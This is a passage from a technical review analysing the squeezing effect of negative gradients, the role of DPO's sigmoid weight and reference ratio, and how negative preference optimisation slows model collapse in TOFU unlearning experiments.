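where s = η‖φ‖² is the effective step size. These are the logit gradients of log p from the previous section, multiplied by the step size. The most likely of the other tokens gets the largest boost. The new probabilities follow by multiplying each old one by the exponential of its logit change and rescaling them to add up to one.

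Take four tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.099 and 0.001, and apply one step of size s = 1 against the last.

| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Multiplier | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | +0.7 | 2.01 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.2 | +0.2 | 1.22 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.099 | +0.099 | 1.10 | 0.06 |
| D (unwanted) | 0.001 | −0.999 | 0.37 | 0.0002 |

Before rescaling, the four products add up to 1.76, so a token gains probability only if its multiplier is above 1.76, and only A's is. B and C lose about a third of their probability, even though their logits went up and the training example did not involve them. A gains 0.099. D could supply only 0.0008 of that, so more than 99% comes from B and C.

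If the unwanted token is A instead, the same step changes the four probabilities to 0.59, 0.28, 0.13 and 0.0011. A becomes less likely and the other three tokens become more likely, as one would expect.

For small steps, a short calculation shows which tokens gain. The log-probability of any token i other than the unwanted one changes by approximately

s(p_i − c), with c = Σ_j p_j² − p_y

A token gains probability if its current probability is above c and loses probability if it is below. The sum of squares measures how concentrated the distribution is, and is close to 1 when one token has nearly all the probability and close to 0 when many tokens share it. In the example, it is 0.54. If D is the unwanted token, c is also about 0.54, so only A gains. If A is the unwanted token, c is −0.16, so every other token gains.

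Ren and Sutherland prove two results that hold for steps of any size: the unwanted token always loses probability, and the most likely of the others always gains. They describe the rest as trends. The formula for c makes these trends precise for small steps:

- If all tokens are equally likely, c is 0 and all the others gain by the same factor.
- If one token has a probability of 0.9 and the unwanted token is very unlikely, c is at least about 0.81. No other token can have a probability above 0.1, so all of them lose.
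- For a given degree of concentration, a smaller p_y means a larger c, so more of the other tokens lose.
- If the unwanted token is itself the most likely one, c is never positive, and all the others gain.

The third trend makes the squeezing effect a particular problem for offline data, whose rejected responses may contain very unlikely tokens from the start. Pushing these tokens down frees almost no probability and mainly causes unintended shifts in probability among other tokens. Methods that sample from the current model mostly push down likely tokens, which spreads probability more evenly.

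Gradient ascent raises the logit of the training token's strongest competitor most, which increases the differences between the competitors' logits. Supervised fine-tuning reverses the signs of these updates, so the strongest competitor's logit falls most and the differences shrink.

Step size has a strong effect because the probabilities depend exponentially on the logits. In the first example, a single step with s = 5 would raise A from 0.7 to 0.97 and leave B with 0.02. The effective step size also grows with the square of the length of φ, so if a network's activations grew during training, the squeezing would be stronger at the same learning rate. Normalising the final activations limits this growth.

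### A simulation with 50 classes

Ren and Sutherland checked the analysis with a small classifier that had 50 classes, five random features and a learning rate of 0.5. They first gave every class a probability of about 0.02 and then lowered the probability of class 42. The other classes gained equal shares of the probability it lost.

They then started from a distribution in which classes 5 to 11 were fairly likely, with class 11 the most likely, and the rest were unlikely. When they pushed down class 11, its probability moved mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10, and the unlikely classes hardly changed. When they instead pushed down class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, class 11 rose sharply and every other class fell, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was stronger with 1,000 classes, but they suggest that the effective step may have been larger in that case, so the experiment does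 not isolate the effect of vocabulary size.

The simulation and the proof both concern a single prediction with fixed features and no positive training signal. DPO also has a positive gradient, which raises the probability of the chosen response. Ren and Sutherland note that this gradient cancels the negative gradient on the rejected response when the two responses have the same context, and they expect squeezing to dominate when the contexts differ. They leave the interaction between the two gradients to future work. In their DPO runs, the model's most likely tokens became more likely while the other responses they tracked became less likely.

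### From memorised to unlikely

In unlearning, the unwanted text usually starts out as the model's most likely output, so gradient ascent should at first spread probability over the alternatives. But each step makes the unwanted token less likely, and after a while the squeezing effect sets in. Repeating the step of size 1 against token A in the example gives the following probabilities:

| Steps | A (unwanted) | B | C | D |
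|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.0011 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.0005 |
| 7 | 0.0004 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

After two steps, the model splits its probability mainly between A and B, much like a model that never learned the answer. After seven, it gives B almost all the probability. C's probability rose for three steps, then fell, and most of it is now gone. Training has replaced one confident prediction with another, and further steps make the new one more confident.

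This matches the course of the TOFU experiments, in which the model briefly came closer to a retrained model and then moved away. The match is only qualitative, since the table covers one token in one context. The example also suggests that stopping early could work if all tokens reached the balanced stage together. In practice, a passage contains some tokens that the model can easily replace and others that it has memorised almost perfectly, so some pass that stage before others reach it.

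Bounded losses reduce the squeezing effect by shrinking the step. In logit space, the gradient of any loss that depends only on p_y is the gradient of log p_y multiplied by a scalar, so these losses differ only in that scalar. For the unlikelihood loss −log(1 − p_y), it is p_y/(1 − p_y), which is about 0.001 when p_y is 0.001. In the first example, one step on the unlikelihood loss would raise A only from 0.7 to about 0.7001, whereas gradient ascent raised it to 0.80.

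A loss whose gradient fades slows the squeezing without changing where the probability goes. Negative preference optimisation also works by shrinking the gradient, and Zhang and colleagues found that it kept TOFU models far more stable. To send the probability somewhere else, a loss has to include information about the other tokens, such as a chosen response or a target distribution.

### From one token to repeated words

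At a single position, the squeezing effect makes the model more certain of a token that it already found plausible. A text made of plausible tokens should be readable, so squeezing alone does not produce text like "when when when". Ren and Sutherland offer squeezing only as a possible explanation for repetition. It could cause repetition in at least two ways.

One explanation, proposed by Ren and Sutherland, is that squeezing makes sampling behave like greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. If the top token at each position has a probability of 0.99, the two methods almost always pick the same token. Welleck and colleagues showed that greedy decoding makes even undamaged models repeat themselves. Once a loop begins, the model is also predicting from a context unlike anything in its training data, so nothing in its training would help it recover. Each step of this explanation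 is plausible, but Ren and Sutherland did not measure how often repetition occurs at different degrees of squeezing.

The other involves the weights that all positions share. In the simplified model, a step on the unwanted token y_t in context t also changes the logits in every other context. If φ_t is the feature vector of the training context and φ′ that of some other context, the logit of token i in that other context changes by

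η(φ_t · φ′)(p_i,t − 1[y_t = i])

where p_i,t is the probability of token i in the training context, and the last term is 1 if i is the unwanted token there and 0 otherwise. Now add up these changes over all positions of a passage, and suppose for simplicity that the dot product φ_t · φ′ is the same positive number for every pair of contexts. The logit of token i then changes everywhere by an amount proportional to

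(the sum of the probabilities the model gave to i) − (the number of times i occurs)

The sum of a token's probabilities across a passage is its expected count under the model. Suppose a passage of 100 tokens contains "when" once, but the model's probabilities for it add up to 3. Gradient ascent then raises the logit of "when" in every context, including contexts that have nothing to do with the passage. If this raises the sum to, say, 4, the gap between the expected and actual counts grows from 2 to 3, and the next update is larger. This continues until one token has almost all the probability in every context. Supervised fine-tuning moves the logit in the opposite direction, so a token whose expected count is too high becomes less likely and the gap shrinks towards zero.

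This calculation shows how a loss applied to a few hundred answers could make a model repeat the same word in reply to any prompt. It also fits the zero scores on TOFU's retain set. But it relies on strong simplifications. In a real network, the dot products differ between contexts and can be negative, the hidden layers change during training, and AdamW rescales the gradients. The claim that this feedback happens in practice is still a conjecture.

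The two samples in the DPO paper weakly support the shared-weights account. The posts had different subjects, yet both summaries ended in the same word, which we would not expect from greedy loops alone. But the model wrote "girl" for one post and a few words about an old woman for the other, so the prompt still had some influence at the start. Two samples from one model are too little evidence to decide whether the account is right. A better test would measure the probability of the repeated word on unrelated prompts throughout training. If shared weights are responsible, that probability should rise even when the prompt contains no repetition.

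Ren and Sutherland come closest to testing whether squeezing causes the repetition. Before running DPO, they fine-tuned a model on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that DPO would no longer push down very unlikely text. This weakened the squeezing. Both this model and the ordinary DPO model produced degenerate answers, but Ren and Sutherland report that the model with less squeezing did so less often. They give examples but no count, and the extra fine-tuning could have helped in other ways, so the result supports a causal link but doesn't establish its size.

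## How far do DPO's reference ratio and sigmoid restrain the rejected-response gradient?

DPO lowers the log-likelihood of the rejected response, as gradient ascent does, but it multiplies each update by a weight that falls as the margin between the chosen and rejected responses grows. At a common setting of β, the weight falls slowly. When the rejected response has become 22,000 times less likely and the chosen response's likelihood has not changed, the weight is still more than half its initial value.

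### Deriving the gradient

For a single preference pair, the DPO loss is

L = −log σ(βm) = log(1 + e^(−βm))

The parameters affect L only through the margin m, so the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors. One is the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin. Since the derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u),

∂L/∂m = −β σ(−βm)

The other factor is the gradient of the margin itself. Regrouping the terms of m gives

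m = [log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)] − [log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)]

The second bracket contains only the frozen reference model, so its gradient is zero. Multiplying the two factors gives

∇L = −β σ(−βm) · [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)]

Both responses' gradients therefore enter each descent step with the same multiple, ηβσ(−βm).

The weight σ(−βm) lies between 0 and 1. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that every pair starts with a margin of zero and a weight of 1/2, and that the weight falls continuously as the margin increases. If training makes the margin negative, the weight rises towards 1, so it can at most double from its starting value. Rafailov and colleagues, who treat β times a response's log-ratio as its reward, interpret the weight as measuring how wrongly the model ranks the two responses.

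### What the reference ratio and the sigmoid each do

The reference model appears in the gradient only inside the weight, and the weight exists only because of the sigmoid. Without the sigmoid, the loss would be −βm and its gradient

−β · [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)]

The reference ratio does not restrain the rejected-response gradient by itself. Without the sigmoid, the reference model's log-likelihoods would add a constant to the loss and leave the gradient unchanged. The loss would then combine supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response with gradient ascent on the rejected one, both at full strength throughout training. This is the baseline whose summaries consisted of the word "when".

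Without the reference model, the sigmoid still shrinks the rejected-response gradient as training proceeds, but the gradient's starting weight differs from pair to pair. Suppose that before training, a long chosen response has a log-likelihood of −120 and a short rejected response has −70. DPO subtracts this initial difference, so the margin starts at 0 and the weight at 0.5. Without the reference model, the sigmoid acts on the raw difference of −50. With β = 0.1, the weight starts at 0.993 and does not fall to 0.5 until the model has closed the gap of 50 nats (units of natural logarithm). If the two log-likelihoods were swapped, the weight would start at 0.007 and the pair would hardly train.

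Such differences are common. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) computed the initial difference for the training pairs of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, under three versions of Llama 3 8B. Even the version that already had preference training gave the rejected response the higher likelihood in about 45% of pairs. The reference ratio measures only the change from each pair's initial difference, so the weight can fade while the model still gives the rejected response the higher likelihood. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction.

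DPO's loss also compares the model with its reference only on the responses in the dataset. In the reinforcement learning that DPO replaces, the penalty for diverging from the reference model applies to samples from the current model, so it covers whatever the model has started to write. DPO's loss has no term for a response outside the dataset, even if the model begins to produce it.

### How quickly the push fades

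Let r_w and r_l be the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, each divided by its probability under the reference model. The weight is then

σ(−βm) = r_l^β / (r_w^β + r_l^β)

Tuan and Wang derive the same expression for the case where the reference model gives both responses equal probability. If the chosen response's probability has not changed, r_w is 1, and once r_l is small the weight is roughly r_l^β. When β is small, this weight falls very slowly as r_l falls. With β = 0.1, the rejected response's probability must fall by a factor of ten billion to reduce r_l^β by a factor of ten.

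The table gives the weight when the chosen response keeps its original probability.

| Drop in the rejected log-likelihood (nats) | r_l | Weight, β = 0.01 | Weight, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.076 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.0067 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.000045 |
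| 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.38 | 0.0067 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The last two columns use β values from the original experiments, where Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.5 for summarisation and 0.1 for their other tasks. After a drop of 10 nats, the weight at β = 0.1 is 40 times the weight at β = 0.5.

These drops apply to whole responses, so their effect on individual tokens depends on length. With β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.01 at a margin of 46 nats. Spread evenly over a 100-token rejected response, that is 0.46 nats per token, which lowers each token's probability by about a third. Over a five-token response, it is 9.2 nats per token, which makes each token about 10,000 times less likely. At low β, the sigmoid is therefore a weaker safeguard for short responses, and also for long ones that differ from the chosen response in only a few words, because most of the margin then has to come from those words.

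β also multiplies the gradient directly. The full coefficient, βσ(−βm), starts at 0.05 for β = 0.1 and at 0.25 for β = 0.5. In plain gradient descent, a higher β thus pushes harder at first and more weakly later, with the crossover at a margin of about 5 nats. AdamW largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient, so with that optimiser the main effect of a higher β is the earlier fading.

A simple calculation shows how much the fading slows training down. Suppose the margin grows by 1 nat per step at the beginning, and that only the weight changes this speed afterwards. Treating the steps as continuous, the number needed to reach a margin m is

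n = ½ · [m + (e^(βm) − 1)/β]

| Margin (nats) | Steps with no fading | Steps, β = 0.1 | Steps, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 150 |
| 20 | 20 | 42 | 22,000 |
| 50 | 50 | 760 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 100 | 110,000 | 5 × 10²¹ |

With β = 0.5, the margin practically stops growing between 10 and 20 nats. With β = 0.1, DPO takes only about twice as long as the unweighted loss to reach 20 nats, and the restraint becomes strong at around 50 nats. Once the restraint is strong, training ten times as long adds about 23 nats at β = 0.1 and about 4.6 at β = 0.5. A real network departs from this calculation because its gradients change in size and updates on one pair affect others, but the logarithmic slowdown would remain because it comes from the sigmoid weight.

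### What a loss based only on the margin leaves open

The DPO loss approaches its lower bound of 0 only as the margin goes to infinity. The chosen response's log-ratio cannot exceed −log π_ref(y_w|x), because its probability cannot exceed 1. If the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4, for example, its log-ratio is at most 0.92 nats. The margin can therefore go to infinity only if the rejected response's log-ratio goes to negative infinity, which means its probability goes to zero.

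Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse DPO assuming that each response occurs in only one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for every response. Under these assumptions, a model minimises the DPO loss whenever it gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response some probability above zero, however small. The minimisers therefore include models that put nearly all their probability on text that occurs nowhere in the dataset. They are the same for every positive β, although β affects how fast training approaches them.

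Fisch and colleagues argue that their assumptions are closer to practice than they look, since most datasets have one or a few labels per pair and models have billions of parameters. But a real model shares its parameters across responses, starts at the reference model and trains for a limited time. The theorem establishes which outcomes the loss permits, but not how often training gets near them.

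Conflicting labels change the picture. If people prefer y_w in a fraction q of their comparisons with y_l, the average loss on the pair is lowest where σ(βm) = q, which gives

m = (1/β) · log[q/(1 − q)]

For q = 0.75, the best margin is 11 nats at β = 0.1 and 2.2 nats at β = 0.5. The gradient widens smaller margins and narrows larger ones. Mixed labels therefore give DPO a stopping point, which it lacks when each pair has a single label, and β affects where training ends.

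*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that if every response sometimes wins, the minimiser gives each one a probability above zero, because the loss would be infinite if one response had zero probability and its rival did not. The probabilities can still be as small as one in a trillion, since the optimal margin fixes only the ratio between them. *C2-DPO* (2025) illustrates this with a graph of the two probabilities, where the optimal solutions form a straight line running down to the corner at which both are zero.

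If β = 0.5, q = 0.75 and the reference model assigns both responses the same probability, the loss is lowest when the chosen response is nine times as likely as the rejected one. Models that assign them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.09 and 0.01, or nine in a billion and one in a billion all have this same minimum loss, although the last model would almost never generate either response.

DPO's loss can even favour a model that has become less likely to produce the chosen response. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) plots the loss for a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. With β = 0.1, a model that doubles the chosen probability to 0.8 and leaves the rejected one at 0.1 has a loss of 0.66. A model that cuts the chosen probability to 0.04 and the rejected one to one in a million has a lower loss, 0.34.

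Cho and colleagues conclude that driving the rejected probability to zero minimises the DPO loss regardless of the chosen response. This is true as long as the chosen probability stays above a positive level, or at least falls more slowly than the rejected one. They also mistakenly write that a rejected probability of zero makes the loss unbounded. The margin becomes infinite, but the loss falls to its minimum of 0.

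To see whether training finds such solutions, Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes. The log-likelihoods of both responses fell, the rejected one faster, and their combined probability also fell. This many passes over so little data exaggerate the effect, and they ran the experiment only once. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that both likelihoods can also fall in Pythia-410M, on a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, even as the model gets better at separating chosen from rejected responses.

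A small DPO step on a pair does guarantee that the pair's own margin will not shrink. If g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two log-likelihoods, the step changes the margin by approximately

ηβσ(−βm) · ‖g_w − g_l‖²

which is never negative. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, claim something stronger, namely that the gap between the two probabilities never shrinks. Their inequality fails when the gradients point in similar directions. For example, let g_l be twice g_w. A step that lowers the chosen log-likelihood by 0.01 then lowers the rejected one by 0.02, and the margin grows by 0.01. But if the chosen response had a probability of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.01, the chosen response loses about 0.005 and the rejected one only 0.0002. The guarantee covers the ratio of the probabilities and not their difference.

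The sigmoid weight creates a further problem because it scales the chosen and rejected gradients equally. If the rejected response's log-probability falls by 10 nats at β = 0.5, the gradient raising the chosen response also drops to about 1% of its initial strength, even if the chosen response is still very unlikely. Tuan and Wang find that DPO stops improving the chosen response once the rejected one's probability is near zero. Supervised fine-tuning would keep raising it.

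### Does a factor of 1/p make DPO's updates unbounded?

Cho and colleagues make a more serious charge against DPO. They differentiate the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability, here called p, and obtain

∂L/∂p = β σ(−βm) / p

One reading is that the factor 1/p causes unbounded updates and numerical trouble as p approaches zero. Similarly, *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) says that updates become stronger for responses that are already unlikely, and *InfoPO* (2025) says that the gradient norm becomes extremely large.

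When β is below 1, DPO's sigmoid weight shrinks too slowly to bound the loss's derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability, p. If the chosen response's probability stays fixed, the weight shrinks like p^β as p approaches 0. The derivative also divides by p, so its magnitude grows like p^(β−1), which goes to infinity.

In the logits, however, the softmax cancels the factor 1/p, as it does under gradient ascent. Consider two responses of one token each. Both logits go through the same softmax, so its normalising term cancels from the difference of the log-probabilities:

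log p_w − log p_l = z_w − z_l

The derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected token's logit is therefore βσ(−βm), and the derivative with respect to the chosen token's logit is −βσ(−βm). Neither contains 1/p. The following figures assume that β = 0.1, the rejected token's probability starts at 0.1, and the chosen token's probability does not change.

| Rejected token's probability | Weight | Gradient in the probability | Gradient in the logit |
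|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| 0.001 | 0.39 | 39 | 0.039 |
| 0.000001 | 0.24 | 24,000 | 0.024 |

While the gradient in the probability grows almost 50,000-fold, the gradient in the logit falls by half.

The same cancellation occurs in the weights of a full network. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, bound the difference between the chosen and rejected gradients in weight space. Its norm is at most 4Tγ, where T is the maximum length of a response and γ is the largest factor by which a small change in the weights can change the logits. The norm of the DPO gradient for one pair is then at most

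4βTγ · σ(−βm)

and the response's probability enters only through the weight. A theorem by Jian and colleagues describes the resulting movement: to first order, one DPO step changes the rejected response's probability by an amount proportional to that probability. A response at one in a million moves by some fraction of one in a million.

These results do not guarantee small gradients in every network. Guo and colleagues assume a limit on γ, but γ can grow during training if the weights grow, as they can under gradient ascent. If γ grows in DPO, the cause is the network's changing weights, not division by p. That division is also unlikely to cause numerical trouble in standard code, which computes log-probabilities directly from the logits and never divides by a probability.

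*SGDPO* (2025) bases a related argument on the ratios r_w and r_l. The loss is r_w/r_l times as sensitive to r_l as to r_w, so the paper concludes that DPO quickly lowers the probability of the rejected response while barely raising that of the chosen one. After the rejected response's log-probability alone drops by 10 nats, this factor is about 22,000. But the imbalance comes from the choice of coordinates, because the loss's sensitivities to the two log-ratios are equal in size at every point.

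A smaller imbalance remains in the logit gradients. After the two responses diverge, their tokens have different contexts, so the 1 − p factors in those gradients no longer cancel. If a chosen token has a probability of 0.9 and a rejected token 0.1, the gradient on the rejected token's logit is nine times as large. This can help the rejected response dominate training, but the gradient per token never exceeds β in size. Cho and colleagues' Bounded-DPO limits how much the rejected response can add to the margin, which can be useful even though DPO's logit gradients are already bounded.

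## Does negative preference optimisation stop the collapse in unlearning?

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is gradient ascent with an extra factor that shrinks as the unwanted text becomes less likely. On TOFU it prevents the sudden collapse that gradient ascent causes, and it works best with a retain loss. It slows the drift from the original model but does not stop it. On some other datasets, models unlearned with NPO have lost much of their general ability or begun to repeat themselves.

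### Deriving NPO from DPO

A forget set resembles a preference dataset in which every pair has a rejected response and no chosen one. Zhang and colleagues therefore took the DPO loss and deleted the chosen response's log-ratio. Let R be the log-ratio of the unwanted response,

R = log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

where the reference model is the model before unlearning. The DPO margin then reduces to −R, and the NPO loss is

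L_NPO(θ) = −(2/β) E[log σ(−βR)] = (2/β) E[log(1 + e^(βR))]

averaged over the forget set. Training begins with R = 0, so the loss starts at (2/β) log 2, which is 13.9 for β = 0.1. It cannot fall below 0.

Differentiating the loss gives

∇L_NPO = E[W · ∇log π_θ(y|x)], with W = 2p^β/(p^β + p_ref^β)

where p and p_ref are the probabilities of the unwanted response under the current model and the reference model. Gradient ascent has the same gradient with W fixed at 1. In NPO, W starts at 1, so the first step is identical to a step of gradient ascent. W falls to one half when the response's log-likelihood has dropped by (log 3)/β, or 11 nats at β = 0.1. For an answer of 50 tokens, that is 0.22 nats per token, which leaves each token with about 80% of its original probability.

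W is twice the DPO weight for a pair whose chosen response hasn't changed in probability. NPO has no chosen response, so its push against the unwanted text weakens whenever that text becomes less likely.

Because NPO drops the chosen response, developers also don't have to supply a replacement answer. When Zhang and colleagues ran DPO with "I don't know" as the chosen response, the model tended to give that answer to commonsense questions too. However, the NPO loss contains no information about what the model should write instead.

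Two other methods from the same period have similar losses. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on single responses marked as good or bad, so it needs no pairs. Distributional Dispreference Optimization aligns a model without positive examples written by people. In the version of KTO that Zhang and colleagues tested, the loss on an unwanted response is

−(2/β) log σ(z − βR)

where z is β times an estimate of how far the model's answers have diverged from the reference model's. With z = 0, this is the NPO loss. If training treats z as a constant at each step, a larger z lowers the weight from 2σ(βR) to 2σ(βR − z). The push then also fades when the model drifts on other answers to the same prompts.

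### Gradient ascent as the limit of small β

As β approaches 0, NPO turns into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove this by subtracting the starting value from the loss on one response, which leaves

(2/β) log[(1 + e^(βR))/2]

For small β, e^(βR) is approximately 1 + βR, so the expression in square brackets is approximately 1 + βR/2. Its logarithm is close to βR/2, and multiplying by 2/β gives R. Averaged over the forget set, R equals the gradient ascent loss minus a constant that depends only on the reference model. The gradients also agree as β approaches 0, because W approaches 1 for any fixed R.

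The loss on a response can fall by at most (2/β) log 2 from its starting value, so this bound also disappears as β approaches 0. The maximum fall is 13.9 at β = 0.1 and 139 at β = 0.01. A very small β therefore keeps the loss formally bounded but lets the model drift almost as far as gradient ascent would.

### How fast the model drifts

Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about the speed of this drift in a much simpler setting, logistic regression with two classes. The model has one weight for each of d input dimensions and is trained by plain gradient descent on n examples to forget. The theorem assumes that the inputs are linearly independent, so n is at most d, and nearly orthogonal, with the dot product of any two at most a constant divided by n. It also assumes limits on the lengths of the inputs and the initial weight vector and, for NPO, a learning rate η of at most 1.

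The theorem measures distance from the start by the changes in the logits of the forget examples, squared, summed and put under a square root. After t steps, this distance lies between two multiples of

ηt/√n under gradient ascent, and

√n · log(1 + Cηt/n) under NPO

where C is a constant that differs between the upper and lower bounds. The constants do not depend on t, though those for NPO depend on β.

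Near-orthogonality means that a step on one example hardly affects the logits of the others, so the proof can follow a single example. Let b be the distance its logit has moved away from its label. Each step of gradient ascent increases b by an amount proportional to 1 − p. Since p only falls, 1 − p stays between its starting value and 1, so b grows linearly.

NPO multiplies the same step by W. Once p is small, it is roughly proportional to e^(−b), so W shrinks like e^(−βb). Treating the steps as continuous gives

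db/dt = c · e^(−βb), and hence b = (1/β) log(1 + βct)

With β = 0.1 and c = 1, the logit moves by 6.9 in 10 steps and by 46 in 1,000. Without the weight, it would move by 10 and by 1,000. Zhang and colleagues describe NPO's divergence as exponentially slower, because the number of steps needed to move a given distance grows exponentially with that distance. NPO still diverges, though, because the logarithm has no upper limit.

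Several parts of the argument do not carry over to a language model. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, and the answers about one author share names and phrases, so their feature vectors are unlikely to be nearly orthogonal. When the vectors overlap, the updates from different examples add up. A language model also makes a prediction at every token. If the 400 answers in TOFU's 10% task had 30 tokens each, there would be 12,000 predictions to unlearn, but the final layer of Llama-2-7B has only 4,096 dimensions. The features also change during training, and AdamW rescales the gradients.

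With only two classes, all the probability taken from one goes to the other, so the squeezing effect cannot occur. The theorem's distance also covers only the forget examples, so it does not limit damage elsewhere. The theorem therefore supports the claim that the weight slows the drift, but it cannot show that a language model will remain usable.

### A small synthetic test

Zhang and colleagues next tried NPO on an artificial classification task with 200 points to forget and 1,000 to retain. Each point has 16 coordinates drawn from normal distributions. Most forget points have label 1, and most retain points have label 0. A fixed random layer turns each point into 128 features, and training changes only the 128 output weights. The theorem doesn't cover this task, because there are more forget points than trainable weights, so the experiment also tests whether the result holds more widely.

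One experiment measured each unlearned model's divergence from a retrained one, separately on the forget data and the retain data. In a version of the task where these two groups of points had different centres, every method except training on random labels came close to the retrained model on the forget data within 1,200 of the 2,000 steps. On the retain data, gradient ascent then kept moving away from the retrained model, with or without a retain loss. NPO with a retain loss drifted slowly and levelled off, as did DPO with random labels as chosen responses. NPO with a retain loss gave the best trade-off between the two divergences.

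Gradient ascent collapsed even though it had a smaller learning rate than NPO. Zhang and colleagues chose each method's rate by a search that required stable training, and NPO's rate was ten times that of gradient ascent, or 500 times in the version where both groups had the same centre. They also used the search to choose β, which gave values between 1 and 10, where the gradient fades much sooner than at 0.1.

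### Results on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO in the TOFU experiments where gradient ascent collapsed, training each method for ten passes over the forget set. They compared NPO with gradient ascent, fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers, DPO and KTO, and ran most of these with and without extra terms to protect the retain set.

On the 1% task, some older methods passed the forget quality threshold of 0.05, but the NPO variants came close to a perfect score. On the 5% task, only NPO variants passed. On the 10% task, every method outside the NPO family stayed below 0.05, and only NPO with a retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's utility. The model trained with NPO and a retain loss gave fluent but factually wrong answers to questions about the forgotten authors, and correct answers to other questions.

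The choice of when to stop training also mattered less with NPO, because its forget quality rose for several passes and then stayed level. Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily after the first pass, which helps any method settle, but gradient ascent still collapsed on the same schedule. They compared the methods at the pass where each had its highest forget quality. A developer could not identify that pass in practice, so the comparison probably overstates how well the unstable methods work.

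Results on the 5% task in *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) confirm the advantage but also show a drawback that the overall utility score only partly reflects. The last three columns give word overlap (ROUGE-L recall). The results are averages over five runs, and NPO here includes a retain loss.

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap, retained authors | Overlap, real authors | Overlap, world facts |
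|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

NPO left the model's answers about real authors and world facts almost unchanged, but the overlap fell by half on the invented authors the model was supposed to remember. These authors most closely resemble the forgotten ones, and the retain loss did not prevent the damage.

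### How much of the work the retain loss does

On the 10% task, Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 5. Utility rose throughout. To their surprise, forget quality also rose as the weight increased from 0 to 2, then fell. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves sentence structure while the NPO term removes specific facts, so the answers resemble those of a retrained model. At higher weights, the NPO term may become too weak to remove the facts.

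The retain loss mattered more as the forget set grew. On tasks that removed 20% and 30% of the authors, only NPO with a retain loss passed the threshold. On the 50% task with standard weights, its forget quality was only about 0.001, though this was still well above the other methods. Zhang and colleagues then raised the retain weight to 5 for the 50% task and to 12 for a 90% task. Forget quality passed 0.05 on both, and utility stayed above 0.55.

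These last results show that the method can work on very large forget sets, but the evidence is narrower than the sizes of those sets would imply. Zhang and colleagues computed forget quality only on the questions from the standard 10% task, because TOFU already provided reworded and wrong answers for them. A developer would also have to choose the retain weight without a retrained model to compare against. In the 90% task, the retain set contains only 400 questions and the retain term has twelve times the weight of the NPO term, so the result depends heavily on ordinary fine-tuning.

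Later work usually treats the retain loss as part of the method. *TULIP* (2026), which proposes choosing which layers to update for each input, includes a retain loss in its NPO baseline. *CALIBURN* (2026) instead classes NPO as a method that needs no retain data, and notes that such methods still noticeably reduce general knowledge. The NPO loss can be computed without a retain set, but most of its best results depend on one.

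### The objection to the reference model

*Simplicity Prevails*, which shares three of NPO's four authors, criticises the method for measuring progress against the original model, a problem Fan and colleagues call reference model bias. W depends only on how far a text's likelihood has fallen from its starting point, but some texts' likelihoods need to fall further than others'.

Suppose the original model gives a strongly memorised answer a log-likelihood of −2 and a weakly memorised one −40, while a retrained model would give both −42. After each drops by 20 nats, their log-likelihoods are −22 and −60. The strongly memorised answer is still 20 nats too likely and the other is already 18 nats too unlikely, but NPO with β = 0.1 gives both a weight of 0.24.

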